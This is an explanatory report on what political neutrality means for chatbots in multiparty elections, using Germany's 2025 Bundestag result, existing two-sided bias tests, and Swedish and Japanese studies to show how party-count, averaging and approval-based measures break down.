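# Defining political neutrality for language models in multiparty systems

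## Parties, voters and the questions people ask chatbots

In a multiparty system, more than two parties regularly win a meaningful share of votes or seats. Most European democracies have such a system, as do Brazil, Indonesia and Israel. Some voters in these countries now put political questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which use a large language model to write replies. A politically neutral reply is, roughly, one that favours no party. This definition leaves much undecided when there are many parties. If a user asks which parties are standing, for example, the reply might name three parties or all 29 in Germany's official result for 2025, and it might give them equal or very unequal space.

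Most answers to that problem start from votes or seats, so it helps to know how one turns into the other.

### From votes to seats

Under proportional representation, a party's share of the seats roughly follows its share of the votes. Under first-past-the-post, which Britain uses for its general elections, the candidate with the most votes in each district wins the district's only seat. Small parties with thinly spread support can therefore survive under proportional representation but mostly cannot under first-past-the-post.

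Many proportional systems have an electoral threshold, a minimum share of the vote that a party needs to win seats. Thresholds keep parliaments from dividing into many small parties, but votes for parties below the threshold don't count towards the allocation of seats. Germany's threshold is 5% of the national vote. A party that wins at least three constituencies also qualifies, and parties of recognised national minorities are exempt.

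Counting the parties in such a system is harder than it looks, because a ballot with 29 names on it may hold two serious contenders or eight. Political scientists usually report the effective number of parties, a measure that Laakso and Taagepera introduced in *"Effective" Number of Parties* (1979). Square each party's share of the vote, add up the squares, and divide 1 by the total:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

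Here p₁ is the first party's vote share written as a fraction, p₂ is the second party's, and so on. Casal Bértoa's *Effective Number of Parties* gives the same formula with seat shares in place of vote shares. Squaring gives large parties much more weight than small ones. A party with 40% of the vote adds 0.16 to the sum, and a party with 4% adds 0.0016.

If two parties have shares of 52% and 48%, the squares of those shares (0.2704 and 0.2304) add up to 0.5008, and N is 2.0. Real two-party systems have values close to that. Trinity College Dublin's *Election indices*, a dataset covering elections up to early 2024, gives 2.09 by votes for Malta's 2022 election and 7.64 for the Dutch election of 2023.

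The measure describes how fragmented a party system is, but it is a poor guide to how many parties there are. Its value is 3.0 for three equal parties, and also for one party with half the vote and three with a sixth each. Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties* warns against reading it as a count of parties, citing work in which a value of 3.00 fits systems with anywhere from three to 23 parties. If the effective number is five or six, a chatbot's designer can conclude that balancing two sides is not enough, but cannot tell from the number which five or six parties to name.

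### The German federal election of February 2025

The example throughout is the German election of 23 February 2025 to the Bundestag, the lower house of the federal parliament. Each voter has two votes, one for a constituency candidate and one for a party, and the party vote largely determines how many seats each party holds. The figures below come from the official final result, published in the Federal Returning Officer's *2025 Bundestag election* (2025), and the seat shares are calculated from them.

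| Party | Second votes, 2025 | Seats, 2025 | Share of seats, 2025 | Seats, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 28.6% | 208 | 33.0% | 197 |
| AfD (far right) | 20.8% | 152 | 24.1% | 83 |
| SPD (centre-left) | 16.4% | 120 | 19.0% | 206 |
| Greens | 11.6% | 85 | 13.5% | 118 |
| Die Linke (left) | 8.8% | 64 | 10.2% | 39 |
| BSW (left on economics, restrictive on migration) | 4.981% | 0 | 0% | did not exist |
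| FDP (economically liberal) | 4.3% | 0 | 0% | 91 |
| SSW (Danish and Frisian minorities) | 0.2% | 1 | 0.2% | 1 |

The CDU and CSU appear here as one party. They sit together in the Bundestag, and no voter chooses between them because the CSU stands only in Bavaria and the CDU everywhere else. Their 28.6% is the sum of two rounded figures, 22.6% and 6.0%.

On these numbers, the effective number of parties by votes is 1 / (0.286² + 0.208² + 0.164² + 0.116² + 0.088² + 0.050² + 0.043² + 0.0004) = 1 / 0.178, or about 5.6, where the last term covers all the remaining parties. By seats it is 4.3. Counting CDU and CSU as two parties raises the vote-based figure by a whole party, to 6.6. This higher figure is the one to compare with the Trinity College Dublin series, which also counts them separately and lists German values of 2.91 in 1976 and 6.50 in 2021.

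The gap between 5.6 and 4.3 comes mostly from the threshold. Parties that won no seats took 13.7% of the vote, or 6,816,156 second votes according to the Bundeswahlleiterin's *Bundestagswahl 2025, Arbeitstabellen* (the same office under its German name). Every party that won seats holds a larger share of the seats than of the votes. The system is still far more proportional than a constituency contest alone would be. The Electoral Reform Society's *Exploring the proportional outcome of Germany's 2025 Federal election* points out that CDU/CSU candidates came first in about two-thirds of the constituencies, yet the two parties hold only a third of the seats.

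Most of the difficulty for any neutrality rule comes from the parties in the bottom three rows of the table. BSW, which the former Die Linke politician Sahra Wagenknecht founded in 2024, won 2,472,947 votes and no seat. The SSW won a seat with about a twentieth of that support or less, because it is exempt from the threshold. The FDP lost all 91 of its seats. A rule of naming the parties in parliament would include the SSW and exclude BSW and the FDP, but it would have given a different result the day before the election.

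BSW fell 9,529 votes short and challenged the count. It argued that officials had credited some of its votes to the similarly named Bündnis Deutschland and overlooked others. The Bundestag refused a recount in December 2025. The Federal Constitutional Court then rejected the party's complaint as inadmissible on 20 October 2026 and published its decision on 18 November. According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, which quotes the court, BSW had not shown concretely enough that there was an error that could have affected seats. The decision was unanimous, according to *BSW-Wahlbeschwerde abgelehnt* (Rath, 2026). The February 2025 result therefore stands. CDU/CSU and SPD govern together with 328 of 630 seats, and Rath notes that they have this majority only because BSW did not enter the Bundestag. The party has since changed its name to Bündnis Soziale Gerechtigkeit und Wirtschaftliche Vernunft,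 keeping the initials.

Researchers also have to choose which parties to include. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) limited *Polistemics*, a benchmark for language models that report party positions, to parties with seats in parliament and "significant national relevance". Their list of seven German parties includes BSW and the FDP but not the SSW. The list is sensible for a national election, but it doesn't match the 2025 seat count.

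### Four kinds of request

Neutrality requires different things depending on what the user asks. Users tend to make four kinds of request, and the differences between them affect almost everything later in this report.

An open question is about an election but doesn't name a party or reveal the user's preference, such as "which parties are standing?" or "what is this election about?" Because the question doesn't specify which parties to include, the reply alone determines each party's visibility, meaning how often, how early and at what length the chatbot mentions it.

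In an issue question, such as "What do the parties say about rent?", the user chooses the topic but not the parties. Some issue questions ask only about parties that hold a certain position. The correct answer to "Which parties want to cap rents?" leaves out several parties, so naming all of them for the sake of balance would be wrong.

When a user asks about one named party ("what is the FDP's position on pensions?"), the chatbot doesn't have to choose which parties to discuss, but its reply still has to be accurate and fairly worded. Peters and colleagues built their benchmark from questions of this kind. The model receives a party, a policy statement and some evidence, and has to report where the party stands. They exclude comparisons between parties and what they call "broader navigation". A good score is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles open questions, where it also has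 to choose the parties.

Some users ask chatbots for voting advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter, a self-described liberal Democrat, who asked Claude to find well-regarded progressive groups and help with strategic voting options. She was torn over the race for mayor and wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from advancing out of the open primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. Equal treatment of the candidates is not relevant in a case like this, because the user has stated a goal and wants a recommendation that serves it. Whether a chatbot should give such a recommendation is a separate question.

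These kinds of question overlap in practice. Someone who writes "I rent a flat in Cologne and can barely afford it, what are the parties offering?" has asked an issue question and disclosed a good deal about how they might vote. Conversations also move from one kind to another. The Los Angeles voter started with a broader question and only later asked for strategy.

### How many people ask

The minority of voters who ask chatbots about politics is no longer tiny. The surveys measure different things, so their figures cannot be compared to show a trend.

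The UK's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used AI chatbots to look into political issues. In the Netherlands, de León, Votta and colleagues surveyed 1,220 citizens in October 2025. One in ten thought it likely that they would ask an AI tool for advice, 13% were unsure and 77% thought it unlikely. Among those aged 18 to 34, 17.2% said it was likely, compared with 5.9% of those 55 and older. The survey asked about advice "on political candidates, parties, or election issues", which covers at least three of the four kinds of request above. The share who would ask a chatbot whom to vote for is therefore probably smaller, although the researchers' blog post presents the results as willingness to ask for voting advice. The researchers also note that the results may be too low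 if people underreport a habit they think others disapprove of.

Figures from 2026 are in the same range. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) surveyed 1,892 Americans in May and found that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 13% of US adults used chatbots for news in general. According to the University of Oxford, the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report, which covers 48 markets and almost 100,000 people, found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10%. None of these surveys separates open questions from issue questions or reports how often people ask about a single party. This is a gap because the share of open questions determines how much a chatbot's choice of parties matters.

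### Voting advice applications

Voters in multiparty countries could already get some of this help from voting advice applications, questionnaires that match a user's answers to parties' stated positions by a published method. The first was a Dutch paper-and-pencil test for school pupils in 1989. Its online successor, StemWijzer, grew from 6,500 users in 1998 to over 9 million in 2023 (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, *Voting Advice Applications*, 2026). People used the German equivalent, the Federal Agency for Civic Education's Wahl-O-Mat, around 26 million times before the 2025 election, though one person can use it several times. Just under 50 million people cast a valid second vote in that election. A census in September 2025 found that at least one such application had been available in more than 80 countries.

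The user reads a list of policy statements, 38 of them in the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat, and marks each as agree, neutral or disagree. Software compares these answers with the parties' own answers to the same statements and ranks the parties by closeness. A basic scoring rule gives two points for identical answers, one point for answers one step apart, and none for opposite answers. With 38 statements the maximum is 76 points, so a party that scores 57 is shown as a 75% match.

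These applications still involve judgement. Garzia and colleagues list four design choices that affect the result: the selection and wording of the statements, the way the application places the parties on them, the matching formula and the display of the ranking. They also cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies that found effects on both turnout and vote choice, though the sizes varied a lot across designs and countries. Still, an outsider can look up the statements, party positions and formula, and rerun the match. A general chatbot's recommendation can't be checked this way, and the chatbots did badly when the Dutch data protection authority compared several of them with these applications in October 2025. The two kinds of tool are also starting to merge. Peters and colleagues mention ElectoMate and wahl.chat, which replace the fixed questionnaire with generated explanations of party programmes.

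### Who appears, in what tone, on which issues

Media researchers worked out what unfair treatment of parties means long before chatbots existed. In a 2000 meta-analysis of studies of US presidential campaign coverage, Dave D'Alessio and Mike Allen separated gatekeeping bias (which stories editors choose to run), coverage bias (how much space or time each side gets) and statement bias (favourable or unfavourable remarks). In 2017, Jakob-Moritz Eberl, Hajo Boomgaarden and Markus Wagner adapted the idea to Austria's multiparty system. Their terms are visibility bias, for how much a party appears; tonality bias, for how favourably the coverage describes it; and agenda bias, for how much the coverage addresses the topics the party wants to campaign on.

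Agenda bias is the easiest kind of bias to miss. Suppose a chatbot answers "What is this election about?" with four paragraphs on migration and one line on housing. Even if the answer names every party, at equal length and in flat language, it will still suit a party that campaigns on migration better than one that campaigns on housing.

The three types of bias also affect some kinds of request more than others. When a user asks what the parties say about rent, the question sets the main topic, so there is little room for agenda bias, but visibility and tone can still be biased. A question about the FDP's pension policy concerns only one party, so any slant must come from the wording or from which parts of the policy the reply mentions. All three types can affect the reply to an open question.

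## Why neutrality tests built for two sides fail with many parties

The best-known tests of political neutrality come from the United States, where treating politics as Democrats against Republicans is usually good enough. They are carefully made for that setting, but in Germany or Sweden a chatbot could do well on them while ignoring half the parties on the ballot.

### How the existing tests work

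Claude's developer, Anthropic, tests for political bias by comparing a model's answers to two requests that mirror each other, such as one from the Democratic side of the healthcare debate and one from the Republican side. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 of these paired prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair of answers, mainly for even-handedness, which means that both show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader also checks whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused.

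Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic still uses the test, and its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Models scored much lower on acknowledging the other side's arguments, with a top score of 46% in 2025.

Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time when both graded the same answers, compared with 85% among human graders in a similar exercise. But the two models' standards differed in at least one way. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

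OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) varies the slant of the question. It uses about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five wordings each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader model scores the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without a good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Strongly charged liberal prompts biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI took its topics from US party platforms and prominent cultural issues, and it excluded web search.

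Left-right scoring, a simpler method, places a model on an economic and a social axis based on its answers to a political questionnaire such as the Political Compass. According to one comment in the LessWrong discussion *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, GPT-5.6 scored furthest left on both axes and GPT-4o was among the most moderate, although OpenAI made both. OpenAI objects that multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of what people do with chatbots.

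*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study by Princeton University researchers for the Algorithms+Elections Project, tested whether ChatGPT's answers depend on who is asking. In the last days before the November midterms, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension put the same election questions to ChatGPT from each person's own account, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which were not told which answers used memory, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Asking twice in each setting allowed the researchers to measure how much answers vary when the setting stays the same, and they subtracted that variation.

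In these preliminary results, memory added about 0.1 points of difference on the seven-point scale. On average, the answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. Two of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice were outright endorsements. Some individual shifts were large, however. For example, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and one rated −3 with it.

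### Seven parties make 21 pairs

With k parties there are k(k−1)/2 pairs. Two parties make one pair, seven make 21, and 15 make 105. The 29 parties in Germany's official 2025 election result make 406.

If a tester kept Anthropic's 1,350 combinations of topic and task and wrote a version of each for seven parties, the model would have to produce 9,450 answers and the grader would have to make 28,350 comparisons between pairs of parties. This is feasible when a machine does the grading. The effect of the extra parties on the score is a bigger problem.

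If the overall score is the share of party pairs that pass, a chatbot can score well while always giving one party a worse answer and treating the others equally well. With k parties, the badly treated party appears in k−1 of the k(k−1)/2 pairs, a fraction of 2/k, and only those pairs fail. The chatbot scores 0% with two parties, because the only pair includes the badly treated one, but 71% with seven parties, 87% with 15, and 93% with 29. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 93% on the two-sided test, but with 29 parties the same score would describe a chatbot that is consistently unfair to one of them.

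Requiring every pair of parties to pass is too strict. If each pair had an independent 95% chance of passing, all 21 pairs among seven parties would pass only 34% of the time, and all 105 pairs among 15 parties about 0.5% of the time. Anthropic similarly says of its own criteria that the more dimensions a test has, the less likely any model is to count as even-handed.

A tester might save effort by ordering the parties from left to right and comparing only neighbours, which takes six comparisons for seven parties. But if the test allows each party to get up to 10% less than the one before it, the last can get as little as 53% of what the first gets (0.9⁶) without any comparison failing. Reporting each party's results separately and looking at the worst one would be better, and it also removes the dilution.

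Paired prompts need two requests that are true opposites. Someone can argue for or against a rent cap, but seven parties may offer a cap, a subsidy, a building programme, a tax change and various mixtures of these, and it's unclear which should form a pair. An open question such as "Which parties are standing?" names no party, so a tester cannot swap one name for another and compare the answers. A model could therefore get a perfect score on Anthropic's test even if it never mentions the Greens unless the user does.

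### How an average of zero hides missing parties

The −3 to +3 scale suits a Senate race between a Democrat and a Republican, but it stops working if someone adapts it to a multiparty system by giving each party a position and averaging.

Take seven imaginary parties, A to G, at −3, −2, −1, 0, +1, +2 and +3. The slant of an answer is the average position of the parties in it, weighted by the share of the answer that each one gets:

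S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here x₁ is the first party's position and w₁ is its share of the answer, and the shares add up to 1. All of these answers score exactly zero:

| How the answer divides its space | Average score | Parties missing |
|---|---|---|
| One seventh to each party | 0 | 0 |
| Half to A, half to G | 0 | 5 |
| All of it to D | 0 | 6 |
| 40% to A, 60% to F | 0 | 5 |

The shares of the k parties have to satisfy only two conditions. They must add up to 1, and the average of the parties' positions, weighted by share, must be zero. That leaves k−2 shares free to vary. With two parties, neither share is free, so if the parties sit at −3 and +3, only an even split scores zero. With seven parties, five shares are free. Measuring the spread of positions too would add one condition and still leave four shares free.

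An answer about Germany's 2025 election could describe Die Linke and the AfD at equal length and omit every other party. It would score near the middle on most left-right scales. But those two parties together won 29.6% of the vote, so the answer would leave out the choices of about seven in ten voters. A tester would have to count omissions directly to notice.

The Princeton finding about the user's own side would also be hard to apply to multiparty systems. For a Democrat, a shift to the left is a shift towards the Democrats, but an answer that moves left by giving Die Linke more room at the expense of the Greens hurts the party that a German Green voter supports.

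### Some party already holds the middle

A developer who accepts left-right scoring will probably aim for the centre. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no point on the spectrum is neutral, because the moderate views between left and right are also political positions. The comment on LessWrong makes the same point by imagining a future GPT-7 that scores in the exact middle of the compass. That model might be neutral, or it might be biased towards "neoliberal centrism".

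Sweden, which has eight parties in parliament, provides data on a problem that can seem theoretical in a two-party country, where no major party stands for the exact midpoint. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in the weeks before the September 2026 election. It adapted a method from *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026), which measures a model's slant through realistic writing tasks and found that all ten models tested were closer to Democratic than Republican voters on a subset of US issues. The Swedish study combined 107 policy propositions with 77 writing tasks and three framings (neutral, positive and negative), which made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in all.

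A classifier model labelled each text from +2 (only arguments for the proposition) to −2 (only arguments against). The researchers averaged the labels for the neutrally framed prompts to get each model's position on each issue. For 97 of the propositions, they compared these positions with the parties' own, taken from Swedish voting advice applications. The distance between a model and a party is the average gap between their positions, from 0 (identical) to a maximum of 4.

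The Social Democrats, the largest party, were closest to all six models, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52. Each model's most distant party was 1.78 to 1.92 away. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle of the Swedish political landscape". A Moderate or Left Party campaigner might say the same result places the models near the Social Democrats.

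The result is weak evidence of a lean, however. GPT's distances to the Social Democrats and the Centre Party differ by less than 0.001, and Grok is practically tied between the Social Democrats and the Moderates. Eight parties also make 28 pairs, and testing so many differences means that each one needs stronger evidence to count as significant. Under the Holm correction that the researchers used, at the usual 5% level, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. None of the differences was significant. With 15 parties the limit would be about 0.0005, so real favouritism towards one party gets harder to establish as the number of parties grows.

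The scale may also have produced part of the pattern. A party could be coded as −2, −1, +1 or +2 on an issue but never as 0. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 on every issue, so its distance from a party would be 1 where the party's position was mild and 2 where it was strong. It would therefore be closest to whichever party took mild positions most often. GPT, which wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues, does have the narrowest range of distances of the six models, from 1.52 to 1.78.

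The study's proposition that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender shows that an average position can mean little. Grok's texts included 11 that argued only for it, 20 that argued only against it and 25 that were roughly balanced, and its average position was −0.459, which no party holds. The Left Party, the Greens and the Centre Party completely agreed with the proposition, the Liberals mildly disagreed, and the Social Democrats, Moderates, Christian Democrats and Sweden Democrats completely disagreed. A single left-right order cannot reproduce these positions, because the centre-left Social Democrats take the same position as the nationalist right and the historically agrarian Centre Party sides with the socialists.

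### Parties that share a position, and parties without one

Japan's lower house election of February 2026 is a good test of left-right scoring outside the West. Voters chose among eleven parties on the proportional ballot. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, gave five models 36,300 invented voter profiles and asked which party each voter should support. Some profiles contained only demographic details such as gender and region, while others added a view on one policy.

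A profile's policy view affected the recommendation far more than its demographics did. Opposing constitutional amendment raised the chance that a model recommended the Japanese Communist Party by 37 to 98 percentage points, and supporting amendment raised the chance that it recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party by 50 to 68 points. A left-right scorer would not flag this as a problem, since the recommended parties matched the voters' left or right leanings.

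Two smaller parties in Japan, Reiwa and the Social Democratic Party, are as left-wing as the Communists on the constitution, nuclear power and other issues. A chatbot that sends every left-leaning voter to the Communists therefore gets the same left-right score as one that divides them among all three. Miyazaki and Hall compared two versions of Grok, one with access to posts on X and one without. With access, the share of recommendations going to Reiwa rose by 1.9 points and the Communists' share fell by 1.0. A tester who averaged left-right positions would barely see this small but real change in which party benefits.

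Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to what the models can access. The Communist Party's website and newspaper are fully open, while major Japanese news outlets block AI companies' crawlers. In 42.2% of GPT-5 Mini's responses, party websites were the largest category of cited sources, and the models often misclassified the Communist newspaper as independent journalism. The explanation is plausible, although citations show only which pages a model linked to, not what determined its recommendation. If it's right, the bias has little to do with ideology, and testing the model for left-wing or right-wing opinions would miss the cause. When profiles included no policy view, the models showed no uniform lean to the left.

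Other parties have no obvious position on the axis. The Shiromani Akali Dal in India competes mainly as a party of Sikh and Punjabi interests, and the SSW in Germany is similar. A tester who scores such a party as zero is in effect treating it as centrist, and leaving it out of every answer would then not change the average. BSW is hard to place because its economic and migration policies fall on opposite sides of the axis and it first campaigned under its leader's name. Averaging its positions would put it near the centre, next to parties that its voters had rejected.

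### Asking each group whether the answer is fair

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes "maximum equal approval", which avoids the axis by asking people to judge answers. A researcher shows an answer to people on each side of a controversy and asks whether it fairly includes their view alongside other views. They can approve of an answer without liking it or agreeing with it. The most neutral answer is the one that both sides approve of at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible. Stray presents this as a way to quantify Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

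With two sides the definition is clear. With more, demanding exactly equal approval can lead to a worse answer for everyone. Suppose surveys of four groups gave these invented results:

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 75% | 70% | 70% | 15% | 57.5% | 15% |
| Y | 52% | 50% | 48% | 46% | 49% | 46% |
| Z | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

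Strict equality selects Z, even though all four groups approve of Y more often. The highest average selects X, which most of group 4 finds unfair. A natural extension is to choose the answer with the highest approval in its least satisfied group:

choose the answer a for which min(A₁(a), A₂(a), …, Aₖ(a)) is largest

Here A₁(a) is the share of group 1 that finds answer a fair. This rule selects Y. With two groups, it usually gives the same result as Stray's original version, because when one group's approval can rise only if the other's falls, the lower approval is highest where the two are equal.

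Unlike counting pairs, this rule gives the same minimum whether the researcher counts two groups that respond in the same way as one group or two. Nobody would have to decide whether the CDU and CSU are one party. The rule also works without a left-right axis, so the SSW and the Akali Dal pose no special problem.

The surveys would be hard to run, though. A random sample of 2,000 German voters would contain about 100 BSW voters, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten points. It would contain about three SSW voters, since the party won only about 0.15% of the vote. Finding 100 of them would take a sample of around 65,000, or a separate survey in the far north of the country. Stray suggests training a model to predict what each group would say, since language models are fairly good at imitating political judgements. I expect the predictions to be worst for small parties, because there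 is the least text and polling about them.

A group that is very hard to please can also have too much influence over which answer is chosen. Partisans tend to see even careful, balanced coverage of a heated topic as biased, and Stray accepts that the best available answer on a question like the war in Gaza might win only 20% approval from each side. If one group out of eight never gives any answer more than 5% approval, the developer ends up choosing between answers that score 4% and 5% with that group and ignores large differences among the other seven. Parties could even encourage their supporters to disapprove. Measuring each group's approval against the highest approval it gives to any answer would help, but it would make the rule more complicated.

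Someone also has to decide which groups to survey. Stray says an issue has as many sides as there are groups with major positions in the debate, and that only significant positions deserve representation. By significant he means "held by many people", or perhaps consequential to many people. He suggests finding the groups through data, such as by clustering people's opinions or looking at who shares whose posts. But clustering doesn't settle how large a group has to be to count. A group can lower an answer's score only if it is above the size cutoff, so the choice of cutoff determines whether BSW, with 4.981% of the vote, has any influence.

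Stray's proposal works best for issue questions. Sweden's eight parties take about three positions on a third legal gender, so an answer that explains all three well might satisfy supporters of every party. An open question about the election is harder because the parties are the sides. Supporters of a party have little reason to call an answer fair if it doesn't name their party, so any answer too short to name every party will get very low approval from at least one party's supporters. A developer still needs a rule for dividing limited space among the parties.

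### What "approximate" neutrality leaves open

Fisher and colleagues think full neutrality is impossible for several reasons besides the lack of a neutral midpoint. Being neutral itself endorses values such as tolerance. Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Training data contains the biases of the people who wrote and selected it. Models also answer with some randomness, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased reply. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so they recommend approximating it and describe eight ways to do so.

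Some of these work equally well with any number of parties. *Uniform neutrality* means a system gives roughly the same answer whoever is asking, written as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where x is the question and K and L are information about two different users. The Princeton audit comes close to measuring this. A researcher could run the same comparison in a country with 15 parties by checking whether the same parties appear with memory on and off. But a chatbot that leaves BSW out of its answers to every user would still pass this test.

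A chatbot that consistently refuses to answer also treats all parties alike, but Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that refusal frustrates users and can withhold information they need. Refusal may also help established parties, since voters have usually heard of them already. In an article on Hall's research, Stanford's business school similarly says that models that veer towards neutrality could reinforce the status quo.

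*Reasonable pluralism*, which means presenting all reasonable viewpoints, is the approximation of neutrality closest to what a voter in a multiparty system needs. Fisher and colleagues represent it as a set of m viewpoints, but they concede that "reasonable" is contentious, that no answer can include every perspective, and that long lists overload the reader. These difficulties are most of the problem in a multiparty election, because the formula doesn't tell a developer what m should be or which parties to include.

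Another approximation of neutrality allows each model to have a slant as long as the models on the market differ enough from one another. Studies in Sweden and Japan suggest that they may not. All six models in the Swedish study were numerically closest to the same party. All five in the Japanese study directed left-leaning voters to the Communists, so switching chatbots would have done little to help a left-leaning voter who supported Reiwa.

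The argument that neutrality is impossible is convincing if neutrality means having no effect on politics and resting on no values. It matters less when comparing two actual answers, one naming three parties and the other eight. Treating neutrality as a matter of degree is more useful, but it assumes a single ranking from less to more neutral. With many parties there are several rankings, because one answer may name more parties while another divides its space more evenly. A developer has to decide which counts for more.

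Tests of how current models handle this are at an early stage. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief by members of the same team, reports that among the ten models evaluated, the open-source ones showed more political bias overall. It calls for more evaluations of which approximations users value.

### Little evidence from outside Europe and the United States

Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based organisation that supports democracy, is one of the few groups to have tested models in languages from smaller markets. Its study *An AI-Powered Audit* tested ChatGPT4, Claude, Falcon 7b, Gemini and Llama on contentious political, social and economic questions in English, Colombian Spanish and Serbian. Language models scored each answer for pluralism, meaning how well it represented a range of viewpoints, and people reviewed the results.

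Several of the models were highly pluralist by default. Scores did not differ significantly between languages, though Serbian had the highest average. The models did worst on the role of the state, especially its use of force and its involvement in the economy, and better on gender. They were also weak at cultural sensitivity and at balancing viewpoints.

This is mildly reassuring about language but is weak evidence about parties, because an answer in Colombian Spanish can present four views on state ownership and score high without naming any Colombian party. The human reviewers also sometimes disagreed with the automated scores on how diverse an answer was, and the models are now several generations old.

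Miyazaki and Hall describe research on political bias in language models as "overwhelmingly US-centric", and OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests fit that description. OpenAI says early results show that its main types of bias are consistent across regions, but its post gives no figures by country. The paired-prompt results Anthropic published in 2025 came mainly from US political debates, although the company has announced a banner for Brazil's 2026 elections that would point users to reliable voting information. Neither company's 2025 test measures which parties a chatbot names when a voter in Brazil, India or Indonesia asks who is standing.

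## Equal mention: the same space for every party

The simplest way to divide an answer is to give every party the same amount. Under equal mention, each eligible party (each party that a neutrality rule says must be considered for a given question, place and date) gets the same visibility:

vᵢ = 1/k

Here vᵢ is party i's share of the total visibility and k is the number of eligible parties. With two parties, each gets half.

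In the German example, the seven main parties, from the CDU/CSU down to BSW and the FDP, would each get 14.3% of the space, or about 43 words of a 300-word answer. That is half the CDU/CSU's share of the vote and more than three times the FDP's.

If every party counts, each of the 28 parties (treating the CDU and CSU as one) would get 3.6% of the answer, about 11 words. The 21 parties outside the main seven would fill three-quarters of the answer, although together they won only 4.5% of the vote.

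No German voter chooses among all 28 parties, because many stand only in some Länder (federal states). The Bundeswahlleiterin's *Reihenfolge der Kreiswahlvorschläge und der Landeslisten auf den Stimmzetteln innerhalb der Länder*, the official ballot order, has 12 to 16 party lists in each of four northern Länder. For North Rhine-Westphalia, wahlergebnisse.nrw's *Wahlvorschläge bei der Bundestagswahl am 23.Februar 2025* has at least 17. A chatbot with access to the user's location can therefore use a smaller k, and the same party would get 8.3% of an answer in one Land and less than 6% in another.

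### Equal time in France and Italy

France applies the rule to radio and television for the last two weeks before a presidential vote. Broadcasters must then give all candidates equal speaking time, which includes everything the candidates and their supporters say on air, and equal airtime, which also includes editorial coverage of the candidates.

The rule used to apply for longer. According to the French constitutional court's *Commentaire Décisions nos 2016-729 DC et 2016-730 DC du 21 avril 2016* (2016), candidates had a right only to "equity", a looser standard that lets time vary with a candidate's importance, until the official list of candidates came out. From then until the official campaign began, speaking time had to be equal and airtime equitable. A 2006 reform moved nominations earlier and stretched this middle period from a few days to about three weeks, so broadcasters had to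 give candidates equal speaking time for a total of five weeks. In 2012 the heads of nine newsrooms protested against the rule in an open letter.

That same year, the court suggested equity for the middle period, and parliament adopted it in April 2016. Broadcasters now weigh each candidate's contribution to the campaign debate and representativeness, which is judged mainly by recent election results and polls. A Sénat committee had voted to keep equal speaking time, and Debout la France, Nicolas Dupont-Aignan's small party, argued that the change undermined the integrity of the election.

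The court conceded that equity treats candidates differently although they are in the same legal situation. It also described a possible cumulative effect, in which candidates of established parties get more time, which improves their chances of winning and strengthens those parties further. It still upheld the law because equity made the debate clearer and gave editors more freedom.

Strict equality still applies to French presidential candidates during the official campaign, which for 2027 opens on 5 April, according to Vie publique's *Présidentielle 2027*. It once applied to parties too. The Conseil constitutionnel (2017) recounts that until 1962 every organisation with candidates in a parliamentary election had the same access to the public channels.

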